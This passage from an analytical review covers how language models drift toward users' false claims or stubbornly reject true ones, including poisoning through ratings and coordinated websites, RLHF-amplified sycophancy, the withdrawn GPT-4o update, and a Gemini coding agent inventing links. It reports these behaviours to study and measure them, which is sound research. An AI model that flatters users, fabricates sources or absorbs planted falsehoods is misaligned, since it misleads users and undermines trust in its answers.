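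This seems to conflict with *Layer of Truth*, where the share of false text decided the outcome. The difference is probably that the honest ratings were about other subjects, whereas the accurate texts in *Layer of Truth* were about the same facts as the false ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings on other subjects push the model in unrelated directions and so can't cancel the malicious ones. If that is right, the useful measure is how much of the training data contradicts a claim, and a large volume of unrelated data gives little protection. Honest ratings would be plentiful for questions about Canberra but might be absent for questions about an obscure company.

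### How preference tuning amplifies agreement

No one has to be malicious for ratings to cause trouble. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when ordinary ratings make a model agree more with users' false claims. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the most common form of preference tuning.) In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and the assistant then trains to get a high reward, r, without moving too far from where it started. For an ideal version of this training, the result is

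new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where β sets how strongly the training pursues reward. Adding up the replies that agree with a false claim, and those that correct it, gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(βr) for agreeing replies ÷ average of e^(βr) for correcting replies).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the fraction in place of the likelihood ratio. But the fraction measures how much people prefer agreement, which has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

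In an example with invented numbers, every agreeing reply gets a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreement, starting at 20% | Agreement, starting at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% | 1.6 in a million |
| 2 | 2.7 | 40% | 2.7 in a million |
| 4 | 7.4 | 65% | 7.4 in a million |

If the training is strong enough, the same small preference for agreement turns a model that occasionally agrees with a falsehood into one that usually does, but it hardly affects a model that almost never agrees. The risk is therefore greatest for claims the model is already unsure about, and small for those it is confident about, such as that Canberra is Australia's capital.

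Under the standard model of how people choose between two replies, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. If nine in ten agreeing replies beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it loses 99% of the time, the average log-odds are slightly below zero, so the correction has the higher average reward. Collecting ratings from people on both sides of a question doesn't help. People who believe Australia's capital is Sydney reward "Sydney", those who believe it is Canberra reward "Canberra", and the reward model can learn from both groups that agreement is good.

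To see how often this happens, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they picked the best-scoring of several replies, increasing the number of candidates led to more agreement with the user on those questions and less on the rest. So the same training can make a model more sycophantic about some claims and less so about others.

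They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, since anyone who shares a misconception will prefer the reply that repeats it. Thumbs up and down in a chat assistant work this way. They don't test the conjecture, but they derive the smallest correction that would stop agreement from rising, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. A developer has to know which claims are false to apply this correction, so it can't protect against a falsehood the developer hasn't spotted.

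### Whether people really reward agreement

Evidence from human ratings suggests the problem may be smaller. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between replies. An AI grader judged how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

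| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so a rater who picked the agreeable reply was often picking the accurate one. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions and the preference for agreement was strongest when users made invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, but the collections differ in many other ways, and preferences about moral claims are only a rough guide to preferences about factual ones.

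A weak preference can still matter, because training amplifies it and a model may learn more generally that agreement is rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the ratings by whether the user was right, and only then training on them. This would have to preserve agreement when the user is right.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree with users. The team had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided correcting users, even on matters of fact. Llama 3.2 3B then trained for 1,000 steps on rewards from a judge that followed either these instructions or ones for the opposite value. It agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages after training on the original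 values, 36.9% after training on their opposites, and 37.9% after training with a neutral judge. The gap between the original and opposite values was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended. With 20 randomly chosen values, some instructions increased sycophancy and others reduced it, so the harm comes from particular instructions and not from AI judges in general.

### The GPT-4o update

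The best-known case of user ratings affecting a released assistant occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

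Before release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The training reward and the trial both measured whether users liked the replies, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent checks.

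Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI held that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Both can be right, because a signal that helps identify many real mistakes can still favor agreement when users are mistaken.

The case is about tone and emotional support more than facts, and OpenAI didn't report whether the update made the model more likely to accept false claims. Several changes were released together, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed. Still, the case shows that a bias in users' ratings can plausibly reach a product with hundreds of millions of users.

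### Asking the public for facts

In June 2025, Elon Musk asked users of the social network X for "divisive facts" to train Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. He wanted statements that were politically incorrect but true. Social Media Today counted more than 100,000 replies. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found many false claims among them, including that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios also found Holocaust denial in the replies.

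The replies were poor evidence because the request appealed mainly to people who disagree with mainstream sources. Some claims would probably have drawn many replies whether or not they were true.

Musk also said that a new version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain on the result. If the rewriting model treated a popular falsehood as true, it could add it to many documents and remove the text that contradicted it. Those documents would then agree with one another, and such agreement made invented documents effective in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues.

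xAI asked for users' assertions as training data, but there is no public evidence that it trained on the replies, and the effect on Grok is unknown. The company didn't answer Axios's request for comment. Grok did praise Hitler in posts a few weeks later, but this followed a change to its standing instructions, which told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. An expert Czopek interviewed said Grok had been trained partly on X posts, so users' claims could have reached its weights without a special request.

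### Websites that repeat claims for AI systems

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that, according to The Decoder, exists to flood the internet with disinformation for AI systems to pick up. In August 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked ten chatbots about a fabricated quotation that the network had spread. In the quotation, the speaker of Moldova's parliament compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

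The 150 sites together provide about as much evidence as one would. But a model trained to predict the next word learns from every page that carries the story, unless the developer removes the copies. Few other pages would mention an invented quotation, so the sites could easily supply most of the text about it.

But NewsGuard's result is weak evidence about training, because the chatbots could search the web. In its wider tests, the share of answers that repeated a false claim about the news rose from 18% to 35% in a year, while the share of questions the chatbots refused to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the rise mainly to web search. Blocking the network's websites isn't a complete fix even for web search. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing those sites directly, it cited the network's social media posts instead.

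More recently, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after it published articles about them. This suggests that one accurate page often isn't enough to correct a chatbot's answer, but it doesn't show whether the false claims came from web search or training, either. To find out whether a network's claim has affected a model's weights, researchers would need to turn off web search and compare models with knowledge cutoffs before and after the network began to spread it.

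## When the users are right

Most of the remedies described so far make a model slower to accept what users say. That helps when users are wrong about Australia's capital, but it does harm when they are right about something the model never learned. Stubbornness means failing to move when the evidence warrants it. It is the same kind of error as drift, because both are gaps between how far a model moves and how far it should:

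error = actual change in log-odds − change the evidence warrants.

Movement towards the users' claim counts as positive, so an error above zero is drift and an error below zero is stubbornness.

A model can drift on one claim and be stubborn about another. Suppose users' insistence on Sydney should not move the model at all, while their reports of Maduro's capture should move its log-odds by 10.8, a likelihood ratio of about 50,000. A model that moves by 5.4 on both claims has an average error of zero, because it moves too far on Sydney and not far enough on Maduro. Making it firmer on every claim would reduce the first error and increase the second.

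### Five claims from 200 users

Suppose an assistant can see, through a shared memory store or a system that collects complaints, that 200 users (an invented number) have made the same claim and kept to it when contradicted. For simplicity, assume that 200 users would certainly do so if the claim were true. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by the probability that they would do so if it were false.

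| Claim | Probability before | Chance of 200 insistent users if it is false | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 1 in a million | about 100% | 1 in a million |
| The United States has captured Maduro | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 83% |
| The bridge into town is closed today | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| A village dates from 1782, not 1872 as the model learned | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 72% |
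| A restaurant poisoned its customers this week | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 20% |

Users have no better access than the model to the facts about Australia's capital, and they tend to make the same wrong guess. Any large assistant would hear that guess from 200 users whether or not it was true. The model should keep believing that the capital is Canberra, say so plainly, and book the trip to Canberra.

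Maduro's capture came after the model's training data ended, so that data shows only that such events are rare. The users have read more recent news. Their reports aren't very independent, since a few news agencies supply most of the coverage and one good hoax could fool everybody. The model should treat the capture as probably real, tell users that it happened after the training data ended, and search before doing anything that depends on it.

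The users who report a closed bridge have each seen it for themselves and have little reason to lie. Training data can't contain today's closures, so the model has almost no evidence against their reports. It should believe the users, tell other drivers what they reported and suggest another route. It should also let the belief expire, because the bridge may reopen tomorrow.

In the village, the training data was wrong, perhaps because several websites copied one typing error. A model should trust its memory of an obscure date much less than its memory of a capital city. But the residents may all have learned the date from the same sign, so 200 reports could be no better evidence than the sign alone. The model should lean towards 1782, give both dates and ask whether anyone has seen a parish record. Someone also needs to tell the developer, since the mistake is in the weights.

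A rival organised the complaints of food poisoning at the restaurant, and they are false. As with the bridge report, only local people could know whether the claim is true, but here somebody has a motive to lie. A campaign is a single source, however many accounts it uses, while genuine customers would be separate sources. More complaints wouldn't help the model tell the two apart, because a campaigner who can open 200 accounts can probably open 2,000. If campaigns hit 1 in 250 honest restaurants, the complaints can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 250. The model should therefore take the claim much more seriously than before but still think it is probably false. It should tell anyone who reports being ill how to contact the food safety authority, pass the complaints to a person for review, and not warn other diners as though the poisoning were established.

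Chatbots already handle some coordinated falsehoods well. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that when NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. However, there is usually some reporting to check an international story against, and there may be none for a complaint about one restaurant.

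### Models that denied real events

Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini correctly answered the question about Maduro's capture that ChatGPT and Perplexity got wrong. Wired had used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Months later, In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026) reproduced a blogger's long argument with ChatGPT over whether the capture had happened.

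Google's Gemini models have had more trouble with the date itself. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, one user quotes the model suggesting that a computer's clock might have been set forward to 2025. That November, Gemini 3 refused to believe Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, about the year. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts that Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. With search on, the model confirmed the headlines he had given it and replied, "You were right about everything." In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another user describes how the model took a draft newsletter for fiction, partly because it didn't believe GPT-5 existed.

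Search can correct a model's answer without removing its disbelief. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, jefftk (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who leads the US Department of War. It gave the right name, but wrote in its reasoning that the 2026 news reports it had found were a sign of "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it decided that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and planned to answer as if they were real. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer this way, after a lot of wasted effort.

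The same disbelief did more damage in a coding tool. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes accepting the agent's offer to add references about a war to a website. The agent made up the links, then explained that it had treated 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini site gave the same user several current, working links.

Old training data is part of the cause. metehan (2026), in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as released in May 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025, a gap of 16 months. The gap was about five months for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

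But an old cutoff doesn't produce the disbelief by itself. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment that held the cutoff fixed. The team trained copies of Gemini 3 Flash, taken from before fine-tuning, on the same 10,000 prompts and changed only the source of the example responses. They tested for date confusion by asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. The confusion persisted in copies trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not in copies trained on the responses used to train Olmo, an open model. Responses from two other developers' models gave a similar result to Olmo's.

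Google DeepMind also found that removing the roughly 5–10% of prompts that mentioned dates hardly reduced the confusion, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's eliminated it. The team suspects that similar behaviour elsewhere in the data has the same effect as the removed examples. A developer who wants a model to accept new facts therefore has to train it on examples of accepting them, because removing examples of disbelief isn't enough.

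### How far search has fixed the problem

Search works well for ordinary questions about the news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. Four of the six scored above 90%, and turning search off lowered accuracy by 31–46%. Scores were lower when the chatbots had no answer options to choose from.

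The same chatbots did much worse when a question contained a subtly false detail. Models that had scored 88–96% on sound questions fell to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. So search had made them good at finding recent facts but not at noticing a user's mistake. The test didn't include users who correctly insisted that an event had happened when the model doubted it.

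Full Fact's list of 39 major errors includes about four in which a model denied something true. Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a market fire AI-generated, both before and after Full Fact published its article about the footage. Full Fact mostly asked about false claims, so the models had little chance to deny true ones. Google objected that the test had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website got the same claims right. Products that could search therefore still denied true claims in 2026, but these sources don't show how often, or whether the latest models still do.

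### Yielding less and learning less

A model that rarely yields to users who are wrong may also rarely accept corrections from users who are right. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, September 2026) measured both tendencies using computer-generated pictures of things such as shapes, gears and stacks of blocks. The program that drew each picture also calculated the right answers. Ten models answered questions about the pictures, and then a user disagreed, proposing a wrong answer if the model had been right and the right answer if it had been wrong. Some users gave a reason and some only expressed doubt.

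The team subtracted the changes models made in a control, where the user only asked for a final answer. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Right answers abandoned, minus control | Wrong answers corrected, minus control | Wrong answers corrected, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.2% | 15.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 10.8% | 28.0% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.2% | 35.3% | 52.2% |
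| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.9% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.4% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| Inkling | 72.8% | 58.2% | 61.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash yielded least, and by the adjusted figures it also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 yielded almost as little but accepted nearly twice as many. A test that counted only abandoned answers would have ranked Gemini ahead of Grok without showing the difference in accepted corrections.

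The unadjusted figures reverse the order because Gemini fixed about 22% of its wrong answers when the user only asked for a final answer, compared with about 3% for Grok. That left Gemini with fewer mistakes for users to correct. If users' corrections never undid those fixes, the corrections led Gemini to fix about 20% of the mistakes it would otherwise have kept, and Grok about 29%. Gemini still looks less open to correction, but by a smaller margin than the adjusted figures suggest.

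Claude Opus 5 abandoned right answers about as often as it corrected wrong ones, which fits its weak response to credible sources in Shapira and colleagues' tests. Sonnet 5 and Inkling abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. That doesn't prove that falsehoods sway them more than truths do, because a model's mistakes tend to be on harder questions, where it is less able to identify a user's correct answer.

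In a separate test with open-ended questions, Jawaid and colleagues replaced the user with three unanimous peers. Gemini's correction rate rose to 77.0% and Grok's to 77.5%, while Gemini abandoned 9.9% of its right answers and Grok 16.4%. So even the firmest models can change most of their wrong answers. The three peers repeated one answer with one justification, so they count as only one source. The justification may have persuaded the models more than the number of peers did, but the test can't separate the two effects.

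### Three policies for an insistent user

One policy is for the model to keep its answer unless the user supplies new evidence. Repetition alone then doesn't change the answer, and every user gets the same one. The policy is easy to test, and it does well on settled facts because most people who dispute them are wrong. But it treats a user's assertion as no evidence, so 200 people who have seen that a bridge is closed would get the same response as 200 people who have guessed that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

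Holding firm also works only if the model recognises new evidence. The blogger minimaxir (2026) tested this with the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that a certain kind of polynomial map never sends two different points to the same place. The conjecture was open from 1939 until July 2026, when an Anthropic researcher posted a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample sends three points to the same place, which anyone can check with algebra. The blogger showed it to 14 models that couldn't search and whose training data predated the discovery.

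Seven models confirmed the counterexample, five wrongly rejected it, one asked for more information, and one ran out of room to answer. The five that rejected it objected that a quantity in the formula wasn't constant when it was, so they may have made an algebra mistake rather than simply trusting what they had learned. The models reached similar conclusions when minimaxir claimed instead that a cat had typed the formula by walking on the keyboard, so the source made little difference for a claim they could check themselves.

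A second policy is for the model to change its belief as far as the evidence seems to warrant. This follows probability theory, and it is the only one of the three policies that can treat the bridge, the village and the restaurant differently without outside help. Shao and colleagues found that strong recent models do the arithmetic almost perfectly when the prompt supplies the numbers, but users don't supply them, so the model has to guess. If the chance of a convincing hoax about Maduro were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 50,000, the probability of his capture would fall from 83% to 9%. A campaign can also fake whatever the model treats as a sign of good evidence, such as first-hand detail.

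The third policy is to look the matter up before taking a side. One official record can settle a question that thousands of users' assertions can't, and the model doesn't have to judge whether its users are honest. But a search takes time and money, and in most products an automated system decides whether to run one. CJR reports that Perplexity said its system had flagged Wired's question about Maduro as "likely fraud" and so may have spent less computing power on it. It should have done the opposite, because a search is most useful when a claim is startling. Search results can also come from the same post that misled the users, in which case they add no evidence. A search may also find nothing about the bridge or the restaurant.

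A model can check a sum or a spelling by working it out again. In September 2026, a user told ChatGPT's voice mode that "seventeen" contains four e's, but it kept saying there were three, even after spelling the word aloud. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee's explanation that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so here. One viral clip doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows why a model should check again when a user objects.

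When a search or a calculation can settle the question, the best default is to use it. Otherwise, the model has to estimate, even if only roughly, how much the users' claims should change its belief. For settled facts, holding firm is a good shortcut because that change should be close to zero anyway.

### Responding without changing the answer

An assistant can take an objection seriously without believing it. If users insist that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it can acknowledge that many people think of Sydney because it is the largest city. That is true whatever the capital is, so the assistant can say it and still believe the capital is Canberra.

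If the model still has no real doubt that Canberra is Australia's capital, it misreports its confidence by telling an annoyed user that the capital is "probably" Canberra. If the user's objection has made the model less sure, the question is whether the evidence justified that change.

An assistant needs much less confidence to flag a claim for review than to state it. Suppose a check costs $50, and missing a real case of food poisoning costs $10,000. The check is worth making at any probability above 0.5%, so a 20% chance easily justifies it, even though the assistant shouldn't repeat the accusation to anyone else. A review can also help far more people than a concession in one chat, since correcting the village's date once can fix it for every user. The review system should group matching complaints into one item, or a campaign could overwhelm the reviewers.

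The two companies' published rules for their models broadly support distinguishing between these responses. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to change their stance solely to agree with a user. They also list outdated information as a reason to express uncertainty, and rank a confident wrong answer, such as ChatGPT's "That didn't happen" about Maduro, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer.

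Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should hold calibrated beliefs based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where they conflict with official bodies, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also avoid deliberate vagueness, which would discourage an insincere "probably". Calibration is the right goal, but it doesn't specify how much evidence 200 users' agreement provides.

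### Training models to resist and to accept

Training a model only to resist persuasion can make it reject valid corrections. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared three kinds of training on cases where another speaker tried to talk the model out of an answer, which was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. Models trained only to resist kept more of their right answers but largely lost the ability to accept corrections. Models trained only to accept persuasion generally had the opposite problem. Models trained to do both had the best overall accuracy.

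The team also had Llama 3.1 70B discuss questions with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The pair's accuracy depended on which model spoke first without balanced training, but was high in either order with it. These models are old now, but warning prompts had a similar side effect on the 2026 models that Shapira and colleagues tested.

Balanced examples teach a model when to change its answer, but not how much to change its confidence. A model could get these examples right by yielding when unsure and resisting when sure, and it would then still deny Maduro's capture. Later methods also teach how much to update, as in the provenance training by Huang, Liu and colleagues and in Bayesian fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate an ideal reasoner's updates. Both need problems for which the developer can calculate the right answer, and a complaint about a restaurant rarely includes the numbers needed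 for that calculation.

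## How to test for calibrated resistance

A common way to test a model's resistance is to disagree with its answers and count how many it changes. This flip rate has an obvious flaw, because a model that never changes an answer gets a perfect score. A better test separates the two kinds of change:

harmful revision rate = right answers changed to wrong ones ÷ answers that were right at first

beneficial revision rate = wrong answers changed to right ones ÷ answers that were wrong at first.

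Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. A user then disagrees with every answer, and proposes the correct answer wherever the model was wrong.

| | Stubborn model | Responsive model |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0% | 22% |
| Harmful revision | 0 of 800 (0%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Beneficial revision | 0 of 200 (0%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Right answers at the end | 800 | 860 |

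The stubborn model has the better flip rate, but the responsive one ends with 60 more right answers. If both had started with 950 right answers, the responsive model would have lost 95 and gained only 35. At these rates, responsiveness helps only if a model starts below 87.5% accuracy, so a tester should report the rates at which each model loses and gains right answers, as well as the final total.

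*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both rates in four small open models. Each model answered alone, read answers from six simulated peers and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and three gave different wrong ones. When all six agreed on one wrong answer, harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six gave the right answer, beneficial revision rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

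The team concludes that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but the design explains part of the gap. As the team notes, the questions a model got wrong are probably harder. The baselines also differed, since unanimity raised the number of peers giving the wrong answer from at most one to six, but the number giving the right answer only from three to six. Of the four models, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest harmful revision rate when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, at 18.4%, but it fixed only 5.0% of its mistakes when all six gave the right answer.

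*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) uses a similar pair of rates to compare ways of making 23 open models firmer. Prompts that demanded an immediate answer protected right answers only by blocking corrections. On a test of general knowledge, the strongest such prompt from earlier research saved 7.9 points of right answers but lost 15.3 points of corrections. Asking the models to reason first improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer themselves.

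Even the two rates together don't show why a model changed its answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged models' answers to arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and when it did, its final answer was right 85–94% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 often just gave in. When a user confidently stated the opposite answer, 98% of Haiku's replies without visible working switched to it.

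### Judging an update by its outcome or by the evidence

Both revision rates classify a change by whether the new answer is right. Shapira and colleagues argue that a tester should judge it by the support available at the time, because the model has no access to the answer key. The two standards give different results in two of four cases, when the new answer is right but unsupported and when it is wrong but supported.

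| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | Both favor changing | Only the evidence standard favors changing |
| Bare assertion | Only the outcome standard favors changing | Both favor holding firm |

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) tested only the two cases where the standards agree. In one, users suggested a wrong answer without evidence, and in the other, they supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist the unsupported suggestions reduced yielding by 32.9 points on a fact-checking dataset, but it also reduced corrections in response to good notes by at least 48.9 points. Training on both kinds of example helped, but resistance and correction still failed to improve together in seven of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Because the test included no misleading notes,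 it can't show whether a model weighs a note's content or trusts anything that looks like a reference.

The argument for judging by outcomes is that users want right answers, and a tester can check for those with an answer key. To judge by evidence, a tester must decide how much the evidence should have changed the model's belief. The tester can calculate that for an invented problem, as Shao and colleagues did, but seldom for a real user's remark.

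The two standards mostly agree over many questions if the test's sources are right as often as the model has reason to expect. Suppose a source contradicts a model 100 times and is right 90 times. If the model always follows the source, it gets 90 answers right, which is the best it can do without more information. A test that includes only the other ten cases would give it a score of zero. Tests in which every user is mistaken have this problem, and adding true claims solves it only if they appear in a realistic proportion.

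### Comparing a model with its own probabilities

Many questions have no answer key, so in *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. They first ask the model how likely an outcome is, then how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it didn't. They use Bayes' rule to calculate from these three numbers the probability the model should give once it has the evidence, and compare that with the probability it actually gives.

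They ask this last question in three versions: the first gives only the evidence, the second adds that some other person expects the outcome, and the third adds instead that the user expects it. The descriptive measure is the change in log-odds from one version to the next. Because the other person and the user hold the same opinion, the change between the last two versions isolates deference to the user. The normative measure is how far the opinion moves the model toward or away from the Bayesian answer.

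For example, suppose a model gives a negotiation a 20% chance of success. It puts the chance of a concession at 60% if the negotiation will succeed and 20% if it will fail. After a concession, Bayes' rule gives a 43% chance of success. Suppose the model's actual estimate is 40% from the evidence alone, 45% when a colleague expects success and 60% when the user does. The user's opinion then raises the estimate by 0.61 more in log-odds than the colleague's does, and the error grows from 3 points to 17. If the estimate had been 25% from the evidence alone and 40% after the user's opinion, the opinion would have reduced the error from 18 points to 3, but only by accident.

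The team found both patterns in six models, using forecasts of conversations and judgments about morals and customs. Replacing the other person with the user raised the log-odds by between 0.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 1.16 (Llama 3.2 1B), which multiplies the odds by 1.07 to 3.2. The user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had moved too far and reduced it when the model hadn't moved far enough. An average over all cases can therefore hide the problem, as in the earlier example of a model that moved equally far on Sydney and on Maduro.

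Calibration reduced the error only when the team applied it to both the starting and final probabilities. They adjusted the models' starting probabilities to match how often the outcomes happened. Doing only that increased the error, because it changed the Bayesian answer but not the model's final answer. Scaling the final odds by the same factor as the starting odds brought the two answers closer together. This method needs known outcomes to calibrate the starting probabilities, so it can't help with questions that will never have an answer.

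The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. BayesSFT trained it on 600 of its own most consistent answers, and BayesDPO trained it to prefer the more consistent of two answers. Both methods significantly reduced the model's distance from Bayes' rule. The table shows how its shifts in log-odds changed.

| Effect on the model's answer | Before | BayesSFT | BayesDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's opinion | −0.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
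| Extra effect if the user holds it | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Total effect of the user's opinion | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

BayesSFT nearly removed the extra influence of the user's own opinion, but it made the model much more responsive to other people's opinions. With five answers averaged per question, it even raised the total effect from 0.51 to 0.77. BayesSFT would therefore be a poor choice for an assistant that needs to resist a falsehood repeated by many people.

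BASIL also leaves out how likely the users' assertions would be if the claim were true and if it were false, which matters most when many users repeat a claim. Its Bayesian answer includes the concession but gives the opinion itself no weight, so a model that sensibly treats an informed user's view as evidence can lose points. A tester could fix this by also asking for those two likelihoods. Consistency alone still wouldn't be enough, because a model could start with an even chance that Sydney is Australia's capital and then follow Bayes' rule perfectly.

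### What happens in later sessions

*BeliefShift* tests models over longer periods, using 2,400 trajectories that each follow one simulated user through 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values or products. In some sessions the user sees new evidence and changes their mind, and in others nothing new happens. The model must state what the user now believes, so the benchmark measures how well a model tracks someone else's beliefs rather than whether its own beliefs drift.

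The paper scores models from 0 to 1 on accepting legitimate change and on resisting drift. It reports a trade-off between the two, but this comes mostly from GPT-4o. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for accepting change and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Among the six models other than GPT-4o, those that did better on one score generally did better on the other, and the smallest, LLaMA-3 8B, came last on both.

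The drift score's deeper problem is that it multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's labelled belief. If the user's belief stays the same, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score however far it drifts. A more useful measure from the same benchmark takes how often the model updates when there is new evidence and subtracts how often it updates when there is none. A model that never updates or always updates scores zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42.

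A model that adopts a falsehood may later drop it. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested this on facts that a model could state correctly in two wordings. A simulated user pushed a false answer in up to four messages. When the model first adopted it, the team saved the conversation and continued it from that point in several ways.

R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer about equally often, in 92.5% and 95.8% of cases. When asked again in the same conversation, R1-Distill-Qwen gave the right answer every time, but Llama did so only 8.0% of the time. A test that stopped at the first false answer would have rated them about the same. The two models faced different questions, because each was tested only on questions it could already answer correctly. In a controlled follow-up on 46 of Llama's false answers, it recovered in 16 cases with the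 whole conversation in its context, and in 42 with only the original question and a neutral reply. The equivalent differences in two other models could have been due to chance.

A model can fail to recover without still accepting the falsehood. In an earlier run with five models, 58 of 126 answers weren't correct, but only 20 of those endorsed the false claim. Most of the other 38 hedged or declined to answer.

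Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured how much of the false claim's influence remains after someone tries to undo it:

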